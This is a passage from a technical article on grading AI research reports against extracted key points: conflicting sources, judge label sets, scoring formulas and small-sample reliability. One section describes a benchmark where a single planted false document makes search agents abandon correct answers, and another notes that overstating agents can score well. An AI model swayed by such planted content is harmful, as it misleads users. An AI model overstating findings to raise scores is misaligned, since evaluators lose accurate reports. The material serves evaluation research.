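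Contradiction rates are much higher in Wan and colleagues' benchmark, which leaves opposed points on the list, than in Ning and colleagues'. Wan and colleagues report rates of 2.8 to 14.3 percent on English tasks and 5.0 to 18.2 percent on Chinese tasks, while Ning and colleagues report 0.3 to 1.7 percent. The benchmarks also use different questions, pages and judges, so the merging rule may explain little of the gap.

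If conflicts between cited pages caused many of the contradictions, systems that cite more pages should have higher contradiction rates. On Wan and colleagues' Chinese tasks, the four systems that averaged about 20 or more references had rates of 12 percent or higher, while three of the four that averaged fewer than four had rates of about 5 or 6 percent. The English tasks show no such pattern.

### Why sources disagree

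Whether a report should give one figure or both depends on why the pages differ. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted search results by the relation between them and defined a suitable response for each category. Their categories are no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and misinformation. The ferry figures could differ for any of four reasons:

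| Reason | In the ferry example | What a faithful report does |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated figure | 7 percent is the provisional count, 4 percent the final one | Gives 4 percent, and may mention the older figure as superseded |
| Different definition or scope | 7 percent covers foot passengers, 4 percent covers all passengers | Gives both and states what each measures |
| Disagreement between experts | Two economists make different allowances for a sunny summer | Gives both, with who holds each view and why |
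| Plain error | The newspaper misread the company's table | Gives 4 percent and does not treat 7 percent as a rival estimate |

When sources conflict because one figure is outdated, dates usually resolve the conflict. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model gave 279 as of March 2024 and added older totals with their dates. Cattan and colleagues accepted that answer. They rejected an answer that presented a total from May 2022 and another source's figure as a disagreement between the two sources.

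Pages that define something differently can seem to contradict each other until someone reads them in full. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a division or the release of a first car. Cattan and colleagues therefore used longer passages from the pages. A key point can be as short as a snippet, so extraction can create similar false conflicts. Requiring each key point to include its date, unit and population would prevent some of them.

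When experts disagree, for example about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, Cattan and colleagues want a neutral summary of the different views. A research report can reasonably go further and argue for one view, as long as it also presents the others.

The main weakness of merging every contradiction into one key point is that it preserves plain errors. The fifth season of the TV series *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017 and ended on 30 May, but one page gave 30 May as the release date. A model included both dates in its answer, and Cattan and colleagues marked it down for trying to reconcile a correct source with a wrong one. That answer would support a key point that said "some sources claim 4 April, while others claim 30 May", but an answer with only the correct date might not.

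Pages can differ without conflicting. For example, "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" are compatible dates for the departure of the Titanic. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a similar distinction to grade search agents. Its judge ignores differences in detail or phrasing and looks for opposed facts, significantly different numbers or clearly opposed conclusions. If the agent has blended conflicting claims into a single conclusion without comment, the judge returns the verdict "conflict missed". A report that averaged the ferry figures to 5.5 percent would be a clear example.

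### How well models handle conflicting pages

Cattan and colleagues tested models on 458 questions, with an average of about nine Google search results for each. Two annotators independently identified the type of conflict and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict for 161 questions, complementary information for 115, conflicting opinions for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for five. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these proportions do not measure how common conflicts are in ordinary searches.

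The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the type of conflict correctly for 65.3 percent of the questions. Always answering "no conflict" would have been right for 35 percent. With a plain prompt, models responded in the expected way 59 to 68 percent of the time. When the prompt included the type of conflict, this rose to 88 to 91 percent.

Questions on which experts disagree were the hardest. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode handled only 36.2 percent of them as expected. It often gave only one view or strongly favoured one. Asking the model to name the type of conflict before answering raised the figure to 73.3 percent.

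A report-to-source check would have missed most of these failures, because an answer that presents one side of a dispute can be accurate in every sentence. Gemini 2.0 Flash handled the conflict as expected in only 62.0 percent of its answers, but the search results supported 98.5 percent of its factual sentences.

Telling a model to always hedge would not solve the problem. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt for a "super-balanced" report, in which the model must avoid definite claims unless several documents clearly and consistently support them. That suits a dispute between experts, but it could make a settled question look open. Cattan and colleagues' models already hedged too often when the pages agreed or when one was out of date.

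These were short answers from 2024 and 2025 models. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models as research agents that run their own searches. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records from which an agent can work out the correct answer, though no single record states it. *DRNOISE* ran every task twice, the second time adding one document that directly states a false answer.

In one task, the agent has to find which supplier had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Directories, certificate entries and arrival records point to Brindle Components. The added document, a short trade review, names Orison Fabrication instead. The table shows averages from three runs, in percent.

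| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |

The agents failed even though they had found some true evidence. In a closer study of one GPT-5.4 run, the agent retrieved the false document and at least one true record for all 100 tasks. But it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records for only 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records directly, it answered 91 tasks correctly even with the false document present.

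A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers in that run from 12 to 28. Instructions to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67, though they were written with this kind of trap in mind. GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in 84.0 percent of the tasks it had previously solved when that answer seemed to come from a trade review, in 82.7 percent when it seemed to come from an audit report, and in 54.3 percent even when it seemed to come from an anonymous forum post.

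The benchmark is deliberately hard because models must piece together the true answer, while the false one is stated outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report stating the correct answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right instead of 12.

Both ways of merging key points would fail on tasks like these. An extraction model that reads one page at a time would extract "Orison Fabrication met both conditions" from the trade review, and only certificate dates and arrival times from the records. No single point would contradict the false one, so the merging model would have no contradictory pair to fuse. A report that correctly named Brindle and cited all the pages would then contradict a key point, while a report that named Orison would support it. The evaluator would have to combine facts from several pages to find the conflict, as the agent should have done.

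### Attaching dates to facts

Zerhoudi and colleagues' NuggetIndex partly solves this problem. It supplies facts to question-answering systems and does not grade reports, but it also has to merge repeated and conflicting facts. Each record contains a subject, a property and a value, such as a company, "chief executive" and that person's name. It also includes the period in which the fact holds, links to the supporting passages and a status of active, deprecated or contested.

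When a new fact arrives, the software looks for stored facts with the same subject, property and scope. It leaves the value out of this search, so it can recognise 4 percent and 7 percent as competing answers to the same question. It then applies these rules:

1. If the values nearly match, it merges the records and keeps the evidence from both.
2. If the property can have several values at once, such as the members of a board, it keeps both facts as active.
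3. If the periods do not overlap, as when one chief executive follows another, it keeps both facts with their own dates.
4. If the periods overlap and the fact with the later start date has at least two independent sources, that fact replaces the other.
5. Otherwise, it marks both facts as contested. The system can pass them to the writing model with a note that the sources disagree.

Applied to key points, these rules would preserve the count of evidence for each point, which ordinary merging hides. They would merge contradictory points only when the contradiction remains unresolved. An evaluator could also remove outdated facts before judging, so that a report with the current figure would not contradict an old one.

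Zerhoudi and colleagues tested the index on TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Compared with ordinary passage retrieval, the index raised the share of facts that were valid at the time of the question from 84.0 to 93.1 percent. The share of answers that mixed facts from incompatible periods fell from 16.1 to 7.2 percent. But recall, the share of relevant facts found, also fell from 49.7 to 34.3 percent among the top 20 results.

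Filtering pages by publication date had far lower recall. Although 92.1 percent of the facts it returned were valid, it found only 0.2 percent of the relevant ones, because an old page can contain a fact that is still true. Removing the periods of validity from NuggetIndex raised recall by 11.8 percentage points but lowered a combined score for valid dates and absence of conflict by 9.5 points. The test provides little evidence about the deprecated status, because only 84 of the 69,903 facts had it.

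The software would still mark the ferry figures as contested, because both describe the toll's first year and each has one source. It would do this even though page D explains why the provisional count was wrong. Periods of validity help when the world changes, but they don't show which of two figures for the same period is correct. Counting sources can also mislead, because the rules assume that the sources are independent. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could miss circular reporting.

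The software also has to work out the dates from the text. The start date it gave was within 30 days of the correct one for 86.8 percent of facts, but it detected only 66.7 percent of end dates, because there is often no sign in the text that a fact has stopped being true. An evaluator who relied on these dates would leave some expired facts on the list, which an up-to-date report would still contradict.

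## Judging whether the report reflects a key point

When the list of key points is final, a language model compares the report with each one. Many of these decisions are easy; if the report never mentions lorries, any judge should see that it omits the lorry figure. Decisions are harder when the report covers the same subject but rewords the point, leaves part of it out or states it more strongly than the source page does.

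### One judgement, step by step

Wan and colleagues give their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the research task, the whole report and one key point. The judge returns a label, a confidence, its reasoning and a list of the aspects that decided the matter. Suppose the key point is "Lorry crossings did not change after the toll began", and a new version of the bridge report contains the sentence "Goods vehicles used the bridge as often after charging started as before." A good answer would look like this:

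| Field | What the judge fills in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | SUPPORTS, OMITS or CONTRADICTS | SUPPORTS |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 | 0.95 |
| Reasoning | An explanation of the label | Goods vehicles are lorries, and they crossed as often as before |
| Key aspects | The words or facts that decided it | "goods vehicles", "as often" |

The judge then starts again with the next key point and the same report.

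The published rates depend only on the label, so a "supports" with a confidence of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. An evaluator could have a person check the low-confidence judgements, but the confidence score may not be very informative. Qi and colleagues note that language models often struggle to assign numerical scores, which is why their relevance filter did not ask the model for one.

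The order of the fields may matter too. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it reasons beforehand, it chooses the label before writing the explanation and may then use the explanation to justify a hasty choice. An evaluator could avoid this by asking for the reasoning first.

The prompt doesn't include the verbatim span, so the judge can't check the key point against the page it came from. Suppose the extraction model turned "Goods vehicle numbers held steady at about 900 a day" into "Lorry crossings fell to about 900 a day". The judge would probably choose "contradicts" for a report that correctly describes steady lorry traffic. With the span, it could detect the mistake, but it would also need a fourth label for faulty key points, because none of the existing three fits.

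Giving the judge the research task can help it identify which details matter, but it may also lead the judge to credit a passage that answers the task well without containing the key point. At this step, Qi et al. and Ning et al. give the judge only the key point and the text to check.

### Label sets

Qi and colleagues ask whether the answer entails the key point. Their judge can reply "yes", "no" or "neutral", but only "yes" earns credit. An answer that contradicts a point therefore scores zero, just like one that never mentions it. That is reasonable for a measure of coverage, but a test of faithfulness needs to separate contradiction from omission.

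Wan and colleagues distinguish omission from contradiction, but their definitions leave some cases unclear. A report omits a point if "it does not mention or address the point at all", and contradicts it if it disagrees with or negates it. Suppose the key point is that car crossings fell by 12 percent and the report states only that they fell. The report addresses the point, so it does not omit it, and it does not disagree with it either. The remaining label is "supports", which they define as affirming, explaining or reinforcing the point. But they describe the score in terms of points that the report has "explicitly covered or supported", and this report does not explicitly cover the figure, so a judge could defend either "supports" or "omits".

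Ning and colleagues record support and contradiction as two separate yes-or-no values for each key point, so a report that conveys only part of a key point gets either full credit or none. By contrast, their separate citation check gives half credit when a cited page supports only part of a claim.

Two benchmarks from 2026 add a partial label. Huang and colleagues use "full", "partial" and "none", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. An answer gets "partial" if it has the core idea but lacks "a critical qualifier, object, mechanism, or condition". The judge must not give credit based on outside knowledge, a useful rule that Wan and colleagues do not include in their prompt. But contradictions and omissions both get "none". An answer that gets a fact backwards rightly scores less than a vague one, but it scores the same as one that leaves the fact out.

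The other benchmark, from *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that analyse regularly updated public data, such as diesel prices and crop forecasts. For each key point, the judge is asked whether the agent's report communicates it and replies with only YES, PARTIAL or NO. These replies are scored in the same way, but the prompt doesn't define PARTIAL or mention contradiction. A one-word reply takes little compute, but it gives no reasons for a person to check.

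An example from Yao and colleagues shows what can happen when there is no label for contradictions. The agent had to describe how world stocks of a crop were changing in a monthly US government forecast. The correct answer was "stable", but the report said "loosening" and still got full coverage credit for that key point. It isn't clear whether the language model or a simpler text-matching step gave the credit. The coverage score alone doesn't show the error, but the agent also fills in a form, and Yao and colleagues catch the error when they compare the form with the correct answers.

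| Used by | Labels | A partial statement | A contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Yes, no, neutral | No credit | No credit, like an omission |
| Wan and colleagues | Supports, omits, contradicts | No clear label | Has its own label |
| Ning and colleagues | Supported or not, contradicted or not | Full credit or none | Has its own score |
| Huang and colleagues | Full, partial, none | Half credit | No credit, like an omission |
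| Yao and colleagues | Yes, partial, no | Half credit | No label defined |

None of these sets has separate labels for both partial statements and contradictions. A test of faithfulness would work better with four labels: supported, partly supported, omitted and contradicted. An evaluator could still combine these to calculate a single score, but would have to judge the report again to separate two kinds of error that shared a label.

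### Why judges compare meaning instead of words

Counting shared words can miss a paraphrase, and it can also score a wrong sentence above a right one. "Car crossings did not change after the toll began" shares eight of its nine words with the key point about lorries but is about different vehicles. The correct sentence about goods vehicles shares only "after" and "the" with the key point.

According to Malin and colleagues, measures of this kind also give every word equal weight, although a few words carry most of the meaning. In the example, "after" counts as much as "lorry". Requiring an exact match is even stricter and works mainly for short answers, such as a name or "yes" or "no". Evaluators can add a list of accepted synonyms, but nobody could list every way of wording a finding in a long report.

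Another approach turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and measures how close the lists are. This handles synonyms better. However, Malin and colleagues point out that two sentences can have similar embeddings just because they are about the same subject. For example, "Car crossings rose after the toll" and "car crossings fell after the toll" may well have similar embeddings, even though they report opposite results.

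Text matching is still useful when the answer is a fixed value. On their easy and medium tasks, Yao and colleagues count a key point as covered if its correct value appears in the report, without using the language model. This saves time, but the value could appear in the wrong context. If the key point were the 12 percent fall in car crossings, a report that mentioned only a 12 percent rise in bus fares would pass. Yao and colleagues don't use the shortcut on hard tasks because a matching value doesn't guarantee that the report conveys the idea.

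An entailment test avoids these problems because it compares what the texts mean. A report can pass even if its wording is completely different from the key point's, and changing a single word can reverse the result. The test depends on a model to interpret both texts correctly. It also checks only whether the report entails the key point, not the reverse, so a report that overstates its source can still pass.

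### Six difficult cases

The table has six made-up pairs for the bridge report. The fourth column gives the right label for a test of faithfulness. If that label is "partial", a judge with only three labels should choose "omitted", because the report lacks something essential to the key point.

| Change | Key point | In the report | Right label | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Lorry crossings did not change after the toll began. | Goods vehicles used the bridge as often after charging started as before. | Supported | Omitted |
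| Rounded number | The toll raised £4.13 million in its first year. | The toll brought in about £4 million in its first year. | Supported | Omitted or contradicted |
| Dropped condition | Island residents pay nothing if they register their cars. | Island residents pay nothing. | Contradicted | Supported |
| "May cause" becomes "causes" | The toll may have caused the fall in car crossings. | The toll caused the fall in car crossings. | Partial | Supported |
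| General statement | Most of the fall in car crossings came at rush hour. | The toll's effect varied over the day. | Partial | Supported |
| Fact in two places | The council doubled the toll in November 2021. | Section 1: The toll began in May 2021. Section 4: The council doubled it after six months. | Supported | Omitted |

Paraphrase should be the easiest case for a current language model, which only has to match, for example, "lorries" with "goods vehicles". Errors are more likely with specialist terms, where a judge may fail to match two expressions that mean the same thing, or may treat related terms as synonyms when experts distinguish them.

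A report that rounds the £4.13 million raised by the toll to "about £4 million" deserves credit, because the rounding doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether the toll cut traffic. A strict entailment test would reject the rounded figure, since "about £4 million" would also be true if the toll had raised £3.9 million. A judge might even see a contradiction between 4 and 4.13.

An evaluator can set a tolerance to make such decisions consistent. Yao and colleagues accept a number that an agent enters in the answer form if it is within a fixed amount or percentage of the correct value. The rounded revenue is about 3 percent too low, so it would pass with a tolerance of 5 percent but not with 1 percent. No single tolerance suits every fact. If one side won a referendum with 50.4 percent of the vote, "about 50 percent" is off by less than 1 percent but doesn't show who won.

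The entailment test can give the wrong answer when a report drops a condition. Suppose the key point is that island residents who register their cars pay nothing, and the report says that all island residents pay nothing. The report entails the key point, since the claim about all residents covers those who register. But the page implies that unregistered residents have to pay, which the report denies, so the right label is "contradicted". The rubric of Huang and colleagues would probably label this "partial" because of the missing condition, giving half credit to a report that could cost its reader money.

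Suppose the page says that the toll may have caused the fall, and the report says that it did. If the toll did cause the fall, it is also true that it may have, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the report supports the point. But the report leaves out the uncertainty about the cause, which is what the page contributes. Judging the point "contradicted" would go too far, because the page leaves open that the toll was the cause.

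As these two cases show, a key-point check can fail a vague but faithful report and pass one that claims more than its source. An agent that overstates every finding could therefore score better than one that is too cautious, although overstatement usually does more harm. The problem is probably not rare, since *Verified Misguidance* lists dropped qualifiers among the typical ways reports distort their sources.

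Checking the report against the source catches both overstatements, since a page that calls the toll a possible cause does not entail that it was the cause. Within the key-point method, the best remedy is to state the limit as a fact in the key point, such as "Residents who have not registered their cars pay the toll" or "The transport office could not tell whether the toll caused the fall". The report's unqualified sentences entail neither of these.

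The report's statement is too general to entail the key point, because it would be equally true if most of the fall had come at night. A judge may still choose "supports" because the report covers the same subject and makes a compatible claim, especially if "omits" is defined as not addressing the point at all. One way to reduce this risk is to turn the key point into a question, here "When did most of the fall come?", and check whether the report answers it. Yao and colleagues give their judge a verification question with each key point, which may help for this reason.

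A report can split a key point across two sentences. If one sentence dates an event to May and another says a second event came six months later, together they entail that the second event happened in November, though neither does alone. The judge has the whole report and could combine them, but it might miss the connection if they are far apart, or reject the key point because the report doesn't mention November explicitly. Maynez and colleagues counted anything a reader could infer from the source as faithful, so refusing the same kind of inference here would be inconsistent.

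### Three ways to miss a key point

Qi and colleagues looked at why answers failed to include key points and found three kinds of miss:

- **Incomplete:** the answer contains part of the point but not all of it. The answer that covered two of five music-licensing terms is their example.
- **Too general:** the point is specific, but the answer mentions it only vaguely.
- **Absent:** the answer leaves the point out. One key point was that developing legal AI software requires AI experts and legal professionals to work together. The answer described an interface for lawyers but no such collaboration.

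The example of the general kind is a question about income statements. The key point recommends three types of analysis: benchmarks, comparisons over time, and measures outside the standard accounting rules. The answer advises the reader to analyse the statement "to understand the company's revenue, expenses, and net income" but names none of the three types, so another annotator might reasonably have called the point absent. Even with a partial label, people and models still have to decide how much of a point the answer must include.

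In the first two kinds, the answer still conveys some of the information, but without a partial label the judge has to treat it as containing either all of it or none. Qi and colleagues count such an answer as a miss. The wording of Wan and colleagues suggests that it isn't one, since an answer that mentions part of a point has not left it out altogether. Different judge models can also classify partial answers differently under the same prompt.

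Giving credit for answers that are incomplete or too general could change scores considerably. GPT-4o scored 57.9 percent on whole documents, so 42.1 percent of the key points counted as misses. Qi and colleagues do not report how many of these misses were incomplete or too general. If half were, half credit would raise the score for the same answers to about 68 percent, and full credit would raise it to about 79 percent.

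Half credit treats very different faults alike. A report that names four of five licensing terms, one that rounds off an important figure and one that leaves out a safety warning could all get 0.5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that borderline matches can add noise to their scores. An evaluator would understand a low score better from the judge's reason for each "partial" than from the number. Huang and colleagues' coverage judge returns only a label for each nugget, so getting those reasons would require a longer prompt.

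### Testing a judge's sensitivity to wording

If a judge responds to meaning, it should give a report the same labels after the wording changes but the content doesn't. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) applied this idea to automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. The researchers altered summaries in seven ways and compared the scores before and after on three datasets. In one alteration, a language model paraphrased the summary, and in another, it rewrote the summary with a less varied vocabulary. For both, the researchers instructed the model not to leave out information or change the meaning.

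MiniCheck and UniEval were the most robust measures overall, with relatively stable scores under most of the alterations. MiniCheck is a small model trained to check whether a document supports a claim, and UniEval turns questions about quality into yes-or-no questions for a language model. This suggests that the choice of checker affects how much a score depends on style.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about key-point judges, because these measures check a summary against its source, whereas a key-point judge looks for a source's facts in the report. It also uses average scores, which can stay the same even if some summaries' scores rise and others fall. Stability under paraphrase isn't enough to make a judge good either, since a judge that labelled every key point "supported" would be perfectly stable but useless.

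A useful test includes some changes that should alter the judge's label and some that should not. An evaluator could take sentences that clearly support a key point and paraphrase each one, which should leave the label unchanged. The evaluator could then write versions that omit the figure, omit a condition, remove "may" or reverse the finding, all of which should lose the label. The results would show which distortions the judge overlooks. A few dozen sentences might be enough to expose a serious weakness before the evaluator runs thousands of judgements.

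Neither Wan and colleagues nor Ning and colleagues describe such a test. Their human studies covered only whole reports, where errors on individual key points can cancel out. Qi and colleagues had people check individual judgements, but they did not vary the wording to see when the judge's verdict would change.

### Long reports

The judge has to search the entire report again for each key point, and research reports can be very long. On English tasks, Wan and colleagues list an average of about 1,200 tokens, or word fragments, for GPT-4o with web search, 5,600 for OpenAI's o4-mini deep-research model, and 64,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the last figure is the length of the reports themselves, they average about the length of a short novel.

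Results from a similar task suggest that models make more errors on longer texts. When Qi and colleagues gave models longer sets of documents, the answers generally included a smaller share of the key points, though several models improved slightly between the 8,000–16,000 and 16,000–25,000 token ranges. Those models date from 2024 or earlier and had to find and write up many facts at once, while a judge looks for only one. A current judge should do better, but it may still miss a sentence deep in a long report and label the point "omitted".

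Splitting the report into sections would give the judge less to read at a time, and the evaluator could count a key point as supported if any section supports it. But the judge would miss facts that it can only work out from two sections, such as the date when the council doubled the toll. It could also miss a qualification, for example if one section states that the toll caused the fall and another explains that the cause is uncertain. It is safer to search for the most relevant passages first and give them to the judge together, with enough surrounding text to make sense of them.

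Asking the judge to quote the report would make some errors easier to find. Qi and colleagues tell their judge to provide snippets from the answer whenever it replies "yes". A program can check that the quoted words appear in the answer, and a person can then quickly see whether they support the key point. The judge could also quote passages that contradict a key point. If the judge finds that a key point is missing, it has nothing to quote, so checking that verdict means searching the whole report again, with a second judge or by hand.

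## Turning labels into scores

Once the judge has labelled every key point, the scores are simple fractions. Suppose the list for a report has *M* key points, of which the report supports *s*, contradicts *c* and omits *o*. The published scores are then:

| Score | Formula | Where the key points come from |
|---|---|---|
| Key point recall (KPR) | *s* / *M* | Pages given to the model, or pages people clicked on |
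| Key point contradiction (KPC) | *c* / *M* | Pages people clicked on |
| Keypoint Supported Rate (KSR) | *s* / *M* | Pages the report cites |
| Keypoint Conflict Rate (KCR) | *c* / *M* | Pages the report cites |
| Keypoint Omission Rate (KOR) | *o* / *M* | Pages the report cites |

KPR and KSR have the same formula, as do KPC and KCR, but the lists of facts differ. A KPR of 70 percent means that the report covers 70 percent of the facts on the same list used for every system, while a KSR of 70 percent means that it covers 70 percent of the facts on the pages it cites.

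KAE gives each key point exactly one label, so KSR, KCR and KOR always add up to 100 percent, and KOR adds no information to the other two. (Wan and colleagues misprint the left-hand side of the KOR formula as "KCR".) Ning and colleagues' judge instead decides on support and contradiction separately, so the same key point can count towards both of their scores, KPR and KPC, if a report gives one figure in its summary and a different one later.

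A benchmark also has to combine the results of many reports. Wan and colleagues' formulas cover only a single report. Qi and colleagues calculate the share for each question and average the shares, so every question counts equally. Pooling all the key points instead would give more weight to questions with longer lists. If one report supports 1 of 2 key points and another supports 10 of 40, the average of the two shares is 37.5 percent, but the pooled share is about 26 percent.

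### Which rate bears on faithfulness

The contradiction rate reflects faithfulness, and the support and omission rates reflect coverage. A report that draws on thirty pages has to leave out most of what they contain, and choosing what to leave out is part of writing it well. If the bridge report omits the residents' exemption, it does not misstate the page. Omitting the lorry figure is more serious, but KOR counts the two omissions equally.

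The older nugget evaluations had a partial remedy, since assessors marked some facts as vital and the rest as merely "okay". According to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), later work refined this into grades of importance by combining the ratings of several assessors. Pradeep and colleagues have a language model assign the labels. One of the resulting scores, which *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) used to test a question-answering system, ignores everything except the vital facts:

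V_strict = vital key points supported / all vital key points

KPR and KSR give every key point the same weight. Suppose an evaluator marks the car and lorry figures as vital and the start date and exemption as okay. A report with only the two traffic figures has a KPR of 50 percent and a V_strict of 100 percent. A report with only the start date and the exemption also has a KPR of 50 percent, but its V_strict is zero, which describes its usefulness much better.

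A report can contradict a key point only if it addresses the subject, so a blank page would have a perfect contradiction rate (KCR) of zero. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the contradicted points by all the points the report supports or contradicts, *c* / (*s* + *c*). None of the three papers reports this figure, but readers can calculate it from the published rates.

### Seven systems on 1,000 questions

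Ning and colleagues scored seven systems on 1,000 questions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The table shows the results, in percent, when each system used its usual commercial search service. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that no key point was both supported and contradicted.

| System | KPR | KPC | Contradicted share of the points taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity deep research | 72.50 | 1.12 | 1.5 |
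| GPT-Researcher | 60.61 | 1.52 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4 search preview | 40.01 | 1.69 | 4.1 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.00 | 0.81 | 2.4 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.92 | 0.97 | 2.9 |
| Search-o1 | 28.92 | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| Search-R1 | 5.52 | 0.81 | 12.8 |

KPR separates the systems clearly. Search-o1 and Search-R1 write short answers, and Ning and colleagues included them partly to check that the metrics would reflect the difference. KPC is much less informative, because all seven rates lie between 0.34 and 1.69 percent. Search-R1 contradicts about one in eight of the facts it addresses, compared with about one in 66 for Perplexity, yet KPC alone makes Search-R1 look slightly more reliable. These figures also depend on contradiction labels, which are rare and harder to check than the others.

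Five of the systems also ran with Ning and colleagues' own search tool. Four gained between 1 and 10 points of KPR, with the largest gain for OpenDeepSearch (from 32.9 to 42.8 percent), and Search-R1 lost about half a point. Some improvement is to be expected, since the tool searches the same 2022 snapshot of the web that supplied the clicked pages.

Even the best system missed more than a quarter of the key points, although it scored about 89 out of 100 for both clarity and insight. Ning and colleagues conclude that systems are now better at writing fluently than at covering a topic thoroughly. That may well be right, but the list of key points is unfiltered, so some of the missing ones were probably background.

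### How many key points are behind the Arena rates?

Wan and colleagues tested eight models on the 100 highest-ranked of their more than 10,000 tasks. The table gives KSR and KCR in percent, along with the smallest whole numbers of supported, contradicted and omitted points that reproduce all three published rates. Those counts are inferred from the percentages, not taken from the paper.

| Model | English KSR | English KCR | Counts that fit | Chinese KSR | Chinese KCR | Counts that fit |
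|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 83.3 | 7.5 | 100, 9, 11 (of 120) | 50.0 | 13.8 | 29, 8, 21 (of 58) |
| GPT-4o mini search | 78.7 | 8.5 | 37, 4, 6 (of 47) | 55.6 | 16.7 | 10, 3, 5 (of 18) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7 | 3.4 | 70, 3, 16 (of 89) | 80.0 | 16.0 | 20, 4, 1 (of 25) |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8 | 2.8 | 28, 1, 7 (of 36) | 60.6 | 6.1 | 20, 2, 11 (of 33) |
| o4-mini deep research | 77.2 | 4.3 | 71, 4, 17 (of 92) | 75.8 | 18.2 | 25, 6, 2 (of 33) |
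| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.1 | 14.3 | 41, 9, 13 (of 63) | 76.0 | 12.0 | 19, 3, 3 (of 25) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62.5 | 10.9 | 40, 7, 17 (of 64) | 76.5 | 5.9 | 13, 1, 3 (of 17) |
| GPT-4o search | 50.0 | 8.9 | 28, 5, 23 (of 56) | 85.0 | 5.0 | 17, 1, 2 (of 20) |

These fits suggest that the rates rest on very few key points. Three arbitrary percentages that add up to 100 would match counts out of 36 or fewer only about once in sixty tries. A match with the largest totals in the table, such as 120, could easily be a coincidence. But all eight Chinese rows fit totals of 58 or fewer, which would be very unlikely if the rates came from thousands of key points or were averages over 100 reports.

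The true totals are probably not multiples of these, such as 72 points for GPT-4.1 in English instead of 36, because all three counts in a row would then have to share a common factor, which is unlikely to happen in row after row. Still, the small totals are puzzling. On Chinese tasks, o4-mini's reports cited 37 pages on average, yet its rates fit a total of just 33 key points. Perhaps the software scored only a few reports, or most of the pages yielded no key points.

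If GPT-4.1 did support 28 of 36 points, the 95 percent interval for its English KSR is about 62 to 88 percent. Six of the other seven models have rates inside that range, and chance could easily produce any of the differences among the top five in English. GPT-4o search is lower than all five by more than chance would usually explain, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro are lower than Grok 4 by more than chance would usually explain. But eight models make 28 pairs, and some pairs will differ by luck. After a standard correction for that, the clearest remaining differences are between GPT-4o search and each of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini.

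GPT-4o search has the highest KSR on the Chinese tasks, at 85 percent, but this is consistent with 17 points out of 20, so the interval is wide, from 64 to 95 percent. There is stronger evidence for Wan and colleagues' remark that Grok 4 does much worse in Chinese than in English, since a fall from 100 of 120 points to 29 of 58 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The contradiction rates are even weaker evidence. Wan and colleagues credit GPT-4.1 with excellent factual precision because it has the lowest contradiction rate (KCR) on the English tasks. By this reconstruction, its reports contradicted only one key point. A second contradiction would have doubled its rate to 5.6 percent and moved it from first to third, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini.

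The uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals suggest, because they treat each key point as an independent trial. An agent that misreads a page may get several of that page's key points wrong. Chaganti accounted for this in his own tests by resampling whole tasks 10,000 times and measuring how much the average varied. A benchmark that publishes key-point scores could do the same, and should at least report the number of key points used to calculate each rate.

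### When each report has its own list

Under KAE, the judge marks an agent's report against a list of key points from the sources the report cites. Suppose two agents answer the question about the bridge toll. Report X cites only a press release, which has three key points, including the 12 percent fall in car crossings. It repeats all three but gives the fall as "traffic of every kind fell by 12 percent". Report Y cites the same press release, the transport office's traffic statistics, a university evaluation and a survey of local firms. Its merged list has 20 key points.

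| | Report X, own list | Report X, Y's list | Report Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points | 3 | 20 | 20 |
| Supported | 3 (100%) | 3 (15%) | 14 (70%) |
| Contradicted | 0 (0%) | 1 (5%) | 1 (5%) |
| Omitted | 0 (0%) | 16 (80%) | 5 (25%) |

Report X gets a perfect score under KAE, although it is less informative and overstates its only source. Its sentence about all traffic contradicts the lorry figure, but that figure is in the traffic statistics, which report X does not cite. When the judge uses the longer list for both reports, the ranking reverses and the judge finds the contradiction.

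More generally, dropping a citation raises a report's KSR whenever the report supports a smaller share of the cited page's unique key points than of the other key points on the list. Citing long pages therefore lowers the score most. If an agent takes one figure from a detailed government study, every other relevant fact in the study can count as an omission. A careful agent that goes back to the original study may score lower than one that takes the same figure from a short news item.

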